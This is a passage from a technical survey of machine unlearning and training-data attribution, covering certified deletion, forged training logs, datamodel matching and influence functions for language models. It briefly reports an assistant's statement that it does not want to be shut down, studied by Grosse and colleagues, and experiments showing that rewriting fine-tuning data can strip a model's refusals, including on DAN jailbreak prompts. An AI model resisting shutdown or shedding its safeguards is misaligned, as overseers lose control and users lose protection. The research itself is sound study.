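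Guo and colleagues tested the method on scene classification with a million images. They extracted features with a network pre-trained on other images and applied the method only to the linear classifier on top. One deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining the classifier. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee doesn't cover the images used to train the feature extractor, and the method doesn't support non-convex losses. Extending it to those losses would require showing that the deleted data had not moved the model from one minimum to another.

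### Objections to the retraining standard

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can define unlearning by the weights it produces, because the same weights can arise with or without the deleted data. Their argument relies on forging a training log, which lists the weights at each step and the batch used to compute the next weights. A developer replaces every batch that contained the deleted example with another batch whose average gradient is nearly the same. The new log is a plausible record of training without the example, and it ends at the original weights. The developer could therefore claim to have deleted the example without changing the model.

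Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended within about $10^{-6}$ of those weights. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, and that an auditor must check which procedure the developer ran. They say the same of certified methods.

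This is a strong argument against trusting weights or logs as proof of deletion. It is weaker against $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, which compares procedures and fixes how the training algorithm samples its batches. A forger chooses batches to imitate steps that used the deleted example, so the forged run still depends on that example. The small error is also less impressive when compared with the effect of one image. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, one image in a batch of 1,000 moves the weights by $10^{-5}$ times the length of its gradient, so an error of $10^{-6}$ is as large as the whole effect of an image whose gradient has length 0.1. Forging also requires suitable substitutes for the deleted example. In the two-weight model, example 1 has no gradient in the direction of $b$, so no batch without example 2 can imitate the steps that raised $b$.

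*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports a second criticism, that retraining with different settings can give a different distribution of models. An edited model might then contain nothing from the forget set and still fail to match one retrained distribution. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by accepting any reference distribution that doesn't depend on the forget set and produces useful models. That loosens the standard, but the reference is still a model that never trained on the deleted data.

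*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows, through theory and experiments, that when a model is trained in stages, such as pretraining and then fine-tuning, the outcome of unlearning with gradients from the forget set alone depends on the order of the stages. An algorithm that ignores this order therefore can't match retraining in every case. The paper concludes that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed target for such algorithms, and calls for a new definition of unlearning where the training history is hard to obtain. The result shows a limit of these algorithms, but a developer who knows the order of the stages can still define the retrained model. Someone who asks for their data to be deleted has no reason to accept a weaker standard just because one family of methods can't meet the usual one.

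### Deleting examples or deleting a behaviour

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. They consider three:

- To remove a bias, the model should get the forget set wrong as often as possible, because its labels represent unwanted behaviour.
- To resolve confusion caused by wrong labels, the model should stop making the mistakes that those labels taught it.
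- To protect privacy, its error on the forget set should be only as high as after retraining. An unusually high error can reveal that someone deleted the example.

SCRUB fine-tunes a copy of the model to stay close to the original's predictions on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. This pushes the error on the forget set very high. For privacy, the method therefore goes back to the checkpoint where that error is closest to the edited model's error on similar images that were never in the training data. This estimates the right error on the forget set without retraining.

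*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines untraining as removing the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. The reference is a model retrained without those examples. It defines unlearning as removing a whole behaviour or concept that the forget set only illustrates, and the reference is then a model retrained without any example of that behaviour or concept. By these definitions, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning is untraining.

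They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, from which a developer wants to remove two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still classifies the circles correctly because it can learn from the other circles in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong. Untraining and unlearning differ even more for a model trained with differential privacy. Such a model depends so little on any single example that untraining one requires no change, while unlearning a concept it has learned would require a large change.

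Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues use "untraining" for privacy requests and for removing mislabelled data or specific copyrighted texts. They use "unlearning" for removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) when the developer has only some of the relevant examples. Confusing the two leads to unsuitable tests. A membership inference attack, which tries to guess whether an example was in the training data, can test untraining, but a model could pass that test and still have the unwanted behaviour. They also cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only part of the corruption.

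The distinction changes which examples to leave out of retraining, but both references are still retrained models. This is a weakness for the broader goal because a developer often can't list every example of a behaviour. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which may come from many different kinds of data. A retrained model might also infer something dangerous from the remaining text, so an edited model could match the reference and still be unsafe.

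### Using attribution to reach the retrained model

Many unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent, but the developer doesn't know where to stop. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. In the two-weight model without a weight penalty, the retrained model predicts 1 for example 2, whose target is 3, so unlearning should raise the loss on that example from 0 to 2. Gradient ascent can't start because the gradient is zero at the trained weights. If the weights were first changed slightly, it could reach a loss of 2 at a prediction of 5 instead of 1, and without a stopping rule it would continue forever.

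Knowing the retrained model's outputs would solve the problem. If we fine-tune the two-weight model to predict 1 for both examples, it ends at $a=1$, $b=0$, which are exactly the weights that retraining produces. Georgiev and colleagues call this oracle matching. To avoid having to retrain, their full method, datamodel matching, predicts the outputs with datamodels, the linear formulas of Ilyas and colleagues:

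1. For each example $x$ in the forget set and in a sample of the retain set, take the current output and subtract the coefficients of the deleted examples. This gives the target $f_x(\hat\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$.
2. Fine-tune the trained model until its outputs match these targets.

This works only if the attribution scores estimate the effect of retraining. In the two-weight model, influence scores computed at the trained weights are zero, so the target for example 2 would be its current output of 3, and fine-tuning would not change the model.

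To test the result, Georgiev and colleagues compare 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of margins, which is zero if the distributions match. An older test measures whether an attacker can distinguish deleted images from images the model never saw. A model that gives every image the same output can pass the older test but would do badly on the new one.

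The experiments used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on part of ImageNet. Some forget sets were random and others contained similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. Oracle matching came close to the retrained distribution with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Datamodel matching was nearly as good as oracle matching and clearly better than earlier gradient-based methods, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The match was worst for some images in the retain set, perhaps because fine-tuning undid part of the original overfitting.

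These compute figures leave out the computation needed to fit the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs. They found that 1,000 networks were enough, which is still about 500 full runs. A developer who expects fewer than 500 deletion requests would therefore use less computation by retraining each time. Replacing the datamodels with TRAK reduces the computation for attribution about a thousandfold, and gives results that are worse than with datamodels but still better than those of the earlier methods.

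As the researchers trained more networks for the datamodels, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) kept rising while the quality of unlearning levelled off. They suggest this is because the LDS tests large random subsets, whereas a deletion request usually involves a small and often coherent group. The method needed only each example's effect on itself to unlearn random forget sets, but for groups of similar images it also needed their effects on one another.

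A linear regression with 100 examples and 400 weights shows why training on the remaining data is so slow to remove the influence of deleted examples. Deleting five examples changed the weights almost entirely in directions that the remaining examples don't constrain, like $b$ in the two-weight model. Training on the remaining examples moves the weights in those directions only through the weight penalty. Oracle matching also trains on the deleted examples, with corrected targets, so it moves the weights in those directions directly.

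The evaluation compares outputs one image at a time, which is a weaker test than comparing distributions of weights. It therefore can't rule out that someone with access to the edited weights could detect the deleted data.

### Using unlearning to estimate attribution

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure, using unlearning to estimate which group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style, contributed most to an image from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps. The target is a model retrained without the group. GUDA approximates that model by unlearning the group from the trained one, then measures how much a lower bound on the generated image's log-likelihood falls.

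During unlearning, the model learns to turn noisy images from the deleted group into similar retained images. A second loss keeps its predictions for retained images close to the original ones. On CIFAR-10, this took 20 epochs per class, compared with 2,400 for retraining. Murata and colleagues compared the results with TRAK, with DAS and D-TRAK (two gradient-based methods for diffusion models), and with plain similarity between images:

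| Method | Agrees on the most influential class | Rank correlation over all classes | Total time for 2,048 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 hours |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | under 1 minute |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 0.258 | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's lead over DAS is about the size of the sampling error, so its main advantage is speed. The low rank correlations show that no method orders the less influential classes well. With only one retrained model per class, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the retraining.

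In a second experiment, GUDA identified the most influential of 16 artistic styles for 46% of images from Stable Diffusion, compared with 34% for image similarity. Each "retrained" model in this test started from the public Stable Diffusion weights and was fine-tuned without one style. It therefore kept whatever it had learned about that style in pretraining, so the scores measure only the style's contribution to fine-tuning.

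Murata and colleagues warn that their unlearning step is not a certified way to delete data. An edited model can be accurate enough to identify the most influential group and still contain traces of the data that unlearning was supposed to remove. On CIFAR-10, switching to a different unlearning method lowered the agreement from 73% to 62%, so anyone who uses unlearning this way has to check it against some real retraining.

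### When a changed response is enough

Whether deletion needs the retrained model depends on what the developer has promised:

| Aim | Test of success | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Honour a privacy request | Nobody can tell that the person's data was in the training set | A model retrained without that data |
| Correct the effect of wrong labels | Predictions improve on the affected inputs | Measured behaviour |
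| Disable a backdoor | The trigger stops working, including on new inputs | Measured behaviour |
| Remove dangerous knowledge | Nobody can obtain it from the model | Measured behaviour, even if a retrained model would do worse |

Deleting data for privacy requires retraining, or a method with a proven bound on how far its result differs from retraining, because the promise is about what the model would have been without the data. For the other three aims, changing the model's behaviour is enough if the change persists under testing. Gradients at the trained weights can help find a suitable edit, because they show which changes to the weights would alter the behaviour. But the local response to removing the data is usually the wrong edit, because it may hardly change a model that already fits the forget set.

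In copyright cases, the model that deletion should produce depends on what the rights holder wants or the developer claims. If the rights holder wants the model to stop reproducing a passage, changing its response is enough, and the developer can test the change by trying to extract the passage. But a developer who claims that the model no longer benefits from the work has to compare it with a model that never trained on that work.

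## Debugging a model and analysing its fine-tuning

A developer debugging a model needs to know which training examples to inspect and what to do with them. An attribution score can be useful for choosing which examples to inspect but still poorly predict the effect of removing them.

### Finding wrong labels

The usual score for finding wrong labels is self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an example on the loss of that same example:

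$$s(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A mislabelled example tends to have a large influence on its own loss, because the other examples pull the model's prediction towards the right label and leave the mislabelled example with a large gradient.

Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST and gave random labels to a tenth of the training images. They then simulated a person checking the images in order of self-influence. With PBRF scores, checking a fifth of the images uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, so roughly two in five checks found an error. Influence-function scores also did clearly better than a random order. Yet influence estimates had failed to predict the results of cold-start retraining for the same kind of network on the same images.

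These results are compatible because a score can detect mistakes without accurately estimating a counterfactual. Take the one-weight model with targets 10, 10, 10 and 2, and suppose that the 2 is a mistake. At convergence the model predicts 8, so the gradient is $-2$ for each 10 and 6 for the 2. Self-influence is proportional to the squared gradient, which is 4 for each 10 and 36 for the 2, so the mistake ranks first. It also ranks first by plain loss, which is 2 for each 10 and 18 for the 2, even though the loss doesn't estimate any counterfactual. Bae and colleagues compared their scores only with random checking, so their experiment doesn't show that influence finds more errors than the loss would.

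Detection also depends on when training stops. If the one-weight model stops at 4, the squared gradients are 36 for each 10 and 4 for the 2, so the mistaken 2 ranks last. Training for too long can also hide a mistake. In the two-weight model, example 2 has zero self-influence whether its target is right or wrong, because the model fits it exactly. The method works best on a model that has learned the general pattern but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

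Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with further training itself instead of a gradient estimate. They flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they were scoring and trained for one more epoch. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a correct one:

| Data | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
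| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.995 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.758 |
| Folktables (income) | 0.627 |

The ranking probably reflects how predictable the labels are. Most film-review sentences are clearly positive or negative, so a flipped label contradicts the text. Age and occupation only loosely determine income, so a flipped income label often looks plausible.

The SST-2 test is evidence that sensitivity is a useful quantity for debugging, but it is an impractical way to find wrong labels. It took about 400 GPU-hours, and a person could have read the sentences in a few minutes.

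For this task, a local score is the sensible choice even for someone who thinks retraining is the right target in general, because the effect of retraining without one example is usually too small to separate from the noise between runs. Once the developer has found the errors, only retraining on the corrected data can reliably show how much better the next model will be without them.

### Correcting a prediction without retraining

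Koh and Liang suggested correcting a wrong prediction by fixing the training examples most responsible for it and then retraining. Schioppa and colleagues replaced the retraining with a few steps from the finished model, because they had found that influence scores lose accuracy as training continues. They tried two versions:

- Find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, change their labels to the answer the model should have given, and train on them.
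- Find the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong prediction and train on them with their labels unchanged.

Each correction could take at most 50 steps. The researchers mixed the selected examples into ordinary training batches in varying proportions, up to slightly more than half of a batch. As a baseline, they relabelled randomly chosen training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

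On SST-2, both versions corrected far more predictions than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps. Training on opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54% of them had the desired label. An example that opposes the wrong answer usually supports the right one when there are only two classes, but with ten it may support one of the eight other wrong answers. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the gain on CIFAR-10 was small because influence scores had predicted the ResNet's behaviour less well.

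A local response is the right target for this procedure, because the developer wants to change the finished model over a few steps. But a successful correction doesn't show that the selected examples caused the error. Relabelling any 50 sentences that resemble the test sentence might work just as well, and the random baseline doesn't rule this out. The first version also teaches the model labels that are mostly false. Schioppa and colleagues checked for side effects by counting how many predictions stayed the same on 50 other test examples, which could easily miss damage to a few percent of inputs. They left the effect on similar examples to later work.

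*Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* applies the same combination of influence scores and extra training to language models. The method is meant to correct models whose training data reflects outdated human preferences, without asking people to review the data.

### Changing the weight or changing the text

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually intervene on the training data by removing examples or giving them more weight, but they can also edit what an example teaches. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares editing with the usual interventions. It builds on earlier findings, including those of *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), that removing or upweighting examples chosen by influence often does little better than doing the same to random ones.

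They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and responses, and scored every training example by its influence on the probability of abstaining on 300 test queries. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, paired with a refusal explaining that she is fictional. One example with a very negative score was a question about an obscure musical comparison, paired with a confident answer.

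The researchers then changed 2.5% of the training data at a time and fine-tuned again from the same base model, with the examples in the same order. They took the examples from either end of the influence ranking or at random, and did one of the following:

- removed them;
- doubled their weight;
- replaced their responses with ones that abstain;
- replaced their responses with ones that answer.

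Removing or doubling the examples had weak and unstable effects, no better than for random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting had much larger effects. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which three of the models abstained after the responses had been rewritten to abstain:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest influence rewritten | Lowest influence rewritten |
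|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Despite the gain, the share of Qwen's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 0.75 to 0.64 when the lowest-influence examples were rewritten.

The influence formula helps to explain the difference between reweighting and rewriting. To first order, replacing an example $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$ moves the weights by

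$$\frac{1}{n}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)\big)$$

Removing an example involves only the gradient on its original response, which is small if the model already fits that response. The model assigns low probability to the rewritten response, so its gradient is large. In the two-weight model, the formula gives zero for removing example 2. But if we change that example's target from 3 to 1, the same formula without damping predicts that $b$ falls from 2 to 0, which is exactly what retraining on the new target produces.

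Luo and colleagues checked the signs of these gradients at the end of the original fine-tuning. Examples that had seemed to discourage abstention got positive scores after their responses were rewritten to abstain. The local gradients therefore had the right sign for the rewritten examples, even though they had poorly predicted the effect of reweighting the original ones.

The influence ranking was useful mainly for choosing prompts. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, and rewriting the examples at either end increased abstention. Ranking by the absolute value of the score also worked well. But topic alone doesn't explain the result. Luo and colleagues also chose examples by how strongly the model's internal representations marked the question as unanswerable. Rewriting those examples to answer the question had a similar effect, but rewriting them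 to abstain had much less effect, probably because many of the responses already abstained.

The advantage over random examples was less consistent for the refusal of harmful requests. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses such requests, rewriting the highest-influence examples to comply cut OLMo2-7B's score from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random examples cut it to 0.63. On DAN, a collection of prompts designed to bypass refusals, rewriting random examples caused the largest drop. Rewriting the highest-influence examples to refuse made the model safer but much more likely to reject harmless requests.

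The removal experiments test influence scores against retraining from the pretrained model without a group of examples, and the scores fail. This may be partly because the scores estimated changes in the log-probability of particular responses, while the experiments counted abstentions. Redundancy could also matter. If many other examples teach a model to abstain, removing 2.5% of the data may change little even when every removed example contributed.

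### When fine-tuning brings the targets together

Retraining a fine-tuned model usually means repeating only the fine-tuning from the pretrained checkpoint, which can take minutes or hours instead of months. Every run starts from the same weights, which are often close to where fine-tuning ends, so one might expect retraining and the local response to agree.

Starting nearby doesn't guarantee that retraining and local sensitivity agree, though. Suppose we fine-tune the two-weight model from $a=1$, $b=1.9$. The model trained on both examples predicts 2 for the test input, the model retrained without example 2 predicts 1.9, and the warm start still predicts 2. The two counterfactual models are now close, but example 2 contributed 0.1 to the prediction and has a sensitivity of zero. Starting closer has shrunk the disagreement and the effect we want to measure by the same proportion.

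The amount of fine-tuning matters more. Let the pretrained model be $a=1$, $b=0$, which fits example 1 but not example 2, and fine-tune it on both examples with a learning rate of 0.01. The table compares how much the test prediction falls if we leave example 2 out of fine-tuning with how much it falls if we leave it out of an equally long period of further training:

| Fine-tuning steps | Left out of fine-tuning | Left out of further training |
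|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

After five steps, the gradient of example 2 has barely changed, so contribution and sensitivity nearly agree, and gradient similarity at the start or end of training would estimate both. After a thousand steps, the model has learned the example, and contribution and sensitivity are almost completely different, even though the model is exactly linear in its weights.

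The targets can also agree after long fine-tuning if the remaining examples, or a weight penalty, lead retraining and continued training to the same weights. Removing one of a hundred similar examples then changes those weights only slightly, and by the same amount under both procedures. The targets are most likely to disagree about a fact that appears in a single document, and that is also the kind of fact for which a developer would most want an attribution.

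MAGIC succeeded with Gemma-2B where methods that used only the final model failed. The effect of small changes to the data was therefore nearly linear, but the final model's gradients had lost much of the information about it. When retraining takes only an hour, a developer can use influence scores to choose a few suspect groups of examples, then leave out each group in turn and fine-tune again with several seeds.

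### Measuring what one new example teaches

Fine-tuning also lets us measure the effect of a single example directly. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) briefly trained a finished model on one new example and recorded how its loss on other examples changed. Because the model hadn't learned the new example, this method avoids the vanishing gradients of examples that a model already fits well.

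In one experiment, a convolutional network trained to recognise clothing then learned single handwritten digits, with each digit assigned to a clothing class. Learning one image of a digit helped most with other images of the same digit. The effects were also roughly symmetric, meaning that learning image $t$ changed the loss on image $p$ about as much as learning $p$ changed the loss on $t$.

The symmetry follows from gradient similarity, which approximates the effect of a single step and doesn't change when the two examples swap places. An influence function is also symmetric when its output is the loss, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. Matelsky and colleagues point out that, undesirably, a noisy image then affects a clean one as much as the clean image affects the noisy one.

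They then tested Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on statements about invented words, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". The effects were less symmetric than in the image network, but the asymmetry did not follow the logic of the statements. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" as separate examples, the model assigned equal probability to "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". It failed in the same way on chains of causes and of set membership, and training on one statement also changed the probabilities of irrelevant ones. The model handled most of these relations much better when the researchers put the same statements in the prompt.

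An experiment with one small model from 2024 and a very small learning rate doesn't support Matelsky and colleagues' broad conclusion that popular models can't generalise or reason in the way they appear to. A model that fails to combine two facts after a brief update might still learn to combine them from longer training on varied text. The experiment is more valuable as a direct measurement of a local response, which requires no Hessian or choice of damping constant. Its main limit is scale, since every training example needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

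### Tracing pretraining data through fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's behaviour may come from pretraining, in which case the examples responsible are not in the fine-tuning data. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by linking an influence calculation for pretraining to one for fine-tuning.

A simple version treats fine-tuning as minimising its own loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$ on distance from the pretrained weights. Removing a pretraining example moves $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ by the usual influence formula. Fine-tuning then passes part of that movement on to the final weights:

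$$\Delta\theta\;\approx\;\alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\;\Delta\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, fine-tuning preserves a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+h)$ of what the model learned in pretraining. With $\alpha=0.01$, that fraction is about 1% where the curvature is 1, and 99% where it is 0.0001. Fine-tuning therefore overwrites what the model learned in pretraining in the directions that the fine-tuning data constrains, and leaves the rest mostly intact.

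SOURCE later replaced the penalty with a survival factor based on the actual learning rate and number of steps. Both approaches need the pretrained checkpoint as well as the final one. With either approach, it is still hard to estimate what an example contributed to pretraining, because the pretrained weights come from a single long run that researchers usually can't repeat.

### Large language models

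Grosse and colleagues faced this difficulty when they studied large language models. The statement about not wanting to be shut down came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed influence scores using the pretrained model. The scores therefore leave out whatever fine-tuning contributed.

Even an influence function is hard to compute at this scale. EK-FAC makes the curvature manageable by treating each layer separately and using much smaller matrices, but the method still requires a gradient for every candidate training passage. Computing these gradients for the whole pretraining dataset would take about as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every statement to be explained.

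One shortcut was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the statement. This reduces the computation but misses any influence from passages that share the statement's theme but few of its words. A less biased method was to compress the gradients of many statements so that they all fitted in memory, then compare each training passage with all the statements at once. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compression barely changed the scores.

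Retraining was infeasible, so they measured accuracy against the PBRF. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA did. This supports EK-FAC as an estimator of the local response, and EK-FAC made the rest of the study possible.

The scores produced several findings about what these models learn from text:

- A few passages had very large influence, but the total was spread over many. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of passages.
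- The shift from shared wording to shared meaning in larger models, as with the shutdown statement, also appeared in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.
- Influence was spread about evenly across the layers. The middle layers accounted for the more abstract connections, and the first and last layers for connections closer to the wording.
- When a model played a role, the most influential passages mostly contained examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating such text rather than planning.

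The scores are easiest to interpret as the effect of training the finished model on a passage once more. A high score means that this extra training would make the output more likely, so the scores are good evidence of which texts the model treats as related. They support the finding about abstraction fairly directly, because that finding concerns how the finished model generalises.

Conclusions about memorisation and imitation depend more on the model's training history. A passage that a model has memorised almost perfectly has a small gradient, so its influence may be small even if it was the original source of an output. A score spread over many passages is therefore weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. A theme shared by an output and a training passage is also weak evidence of imitation. Ruling out planning would take evidence about how the model produced its answer, which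 a list of training passages can't provide.

The comparison with the PBRF doesn't address these doubts, because it tests only whether EK-FAC estimates the local response accurately, not whether that response reflects how training produced the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues also held the attention layers and embeddings fixed, so the scores miss any influence that passes through changes to those weights.

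Researchers can use smaller models to test whether the passages that the scores identify cause the behaviour. They can remove those passages, or that type of passage, and repeat the training. Fine-tuning experiments make such tests practical, and results from Luo and colleagues show why they are necessary. Their influence scores also came from EK-FAC, but removing the highest-scoring examples had no reliable effect on the behaviour.
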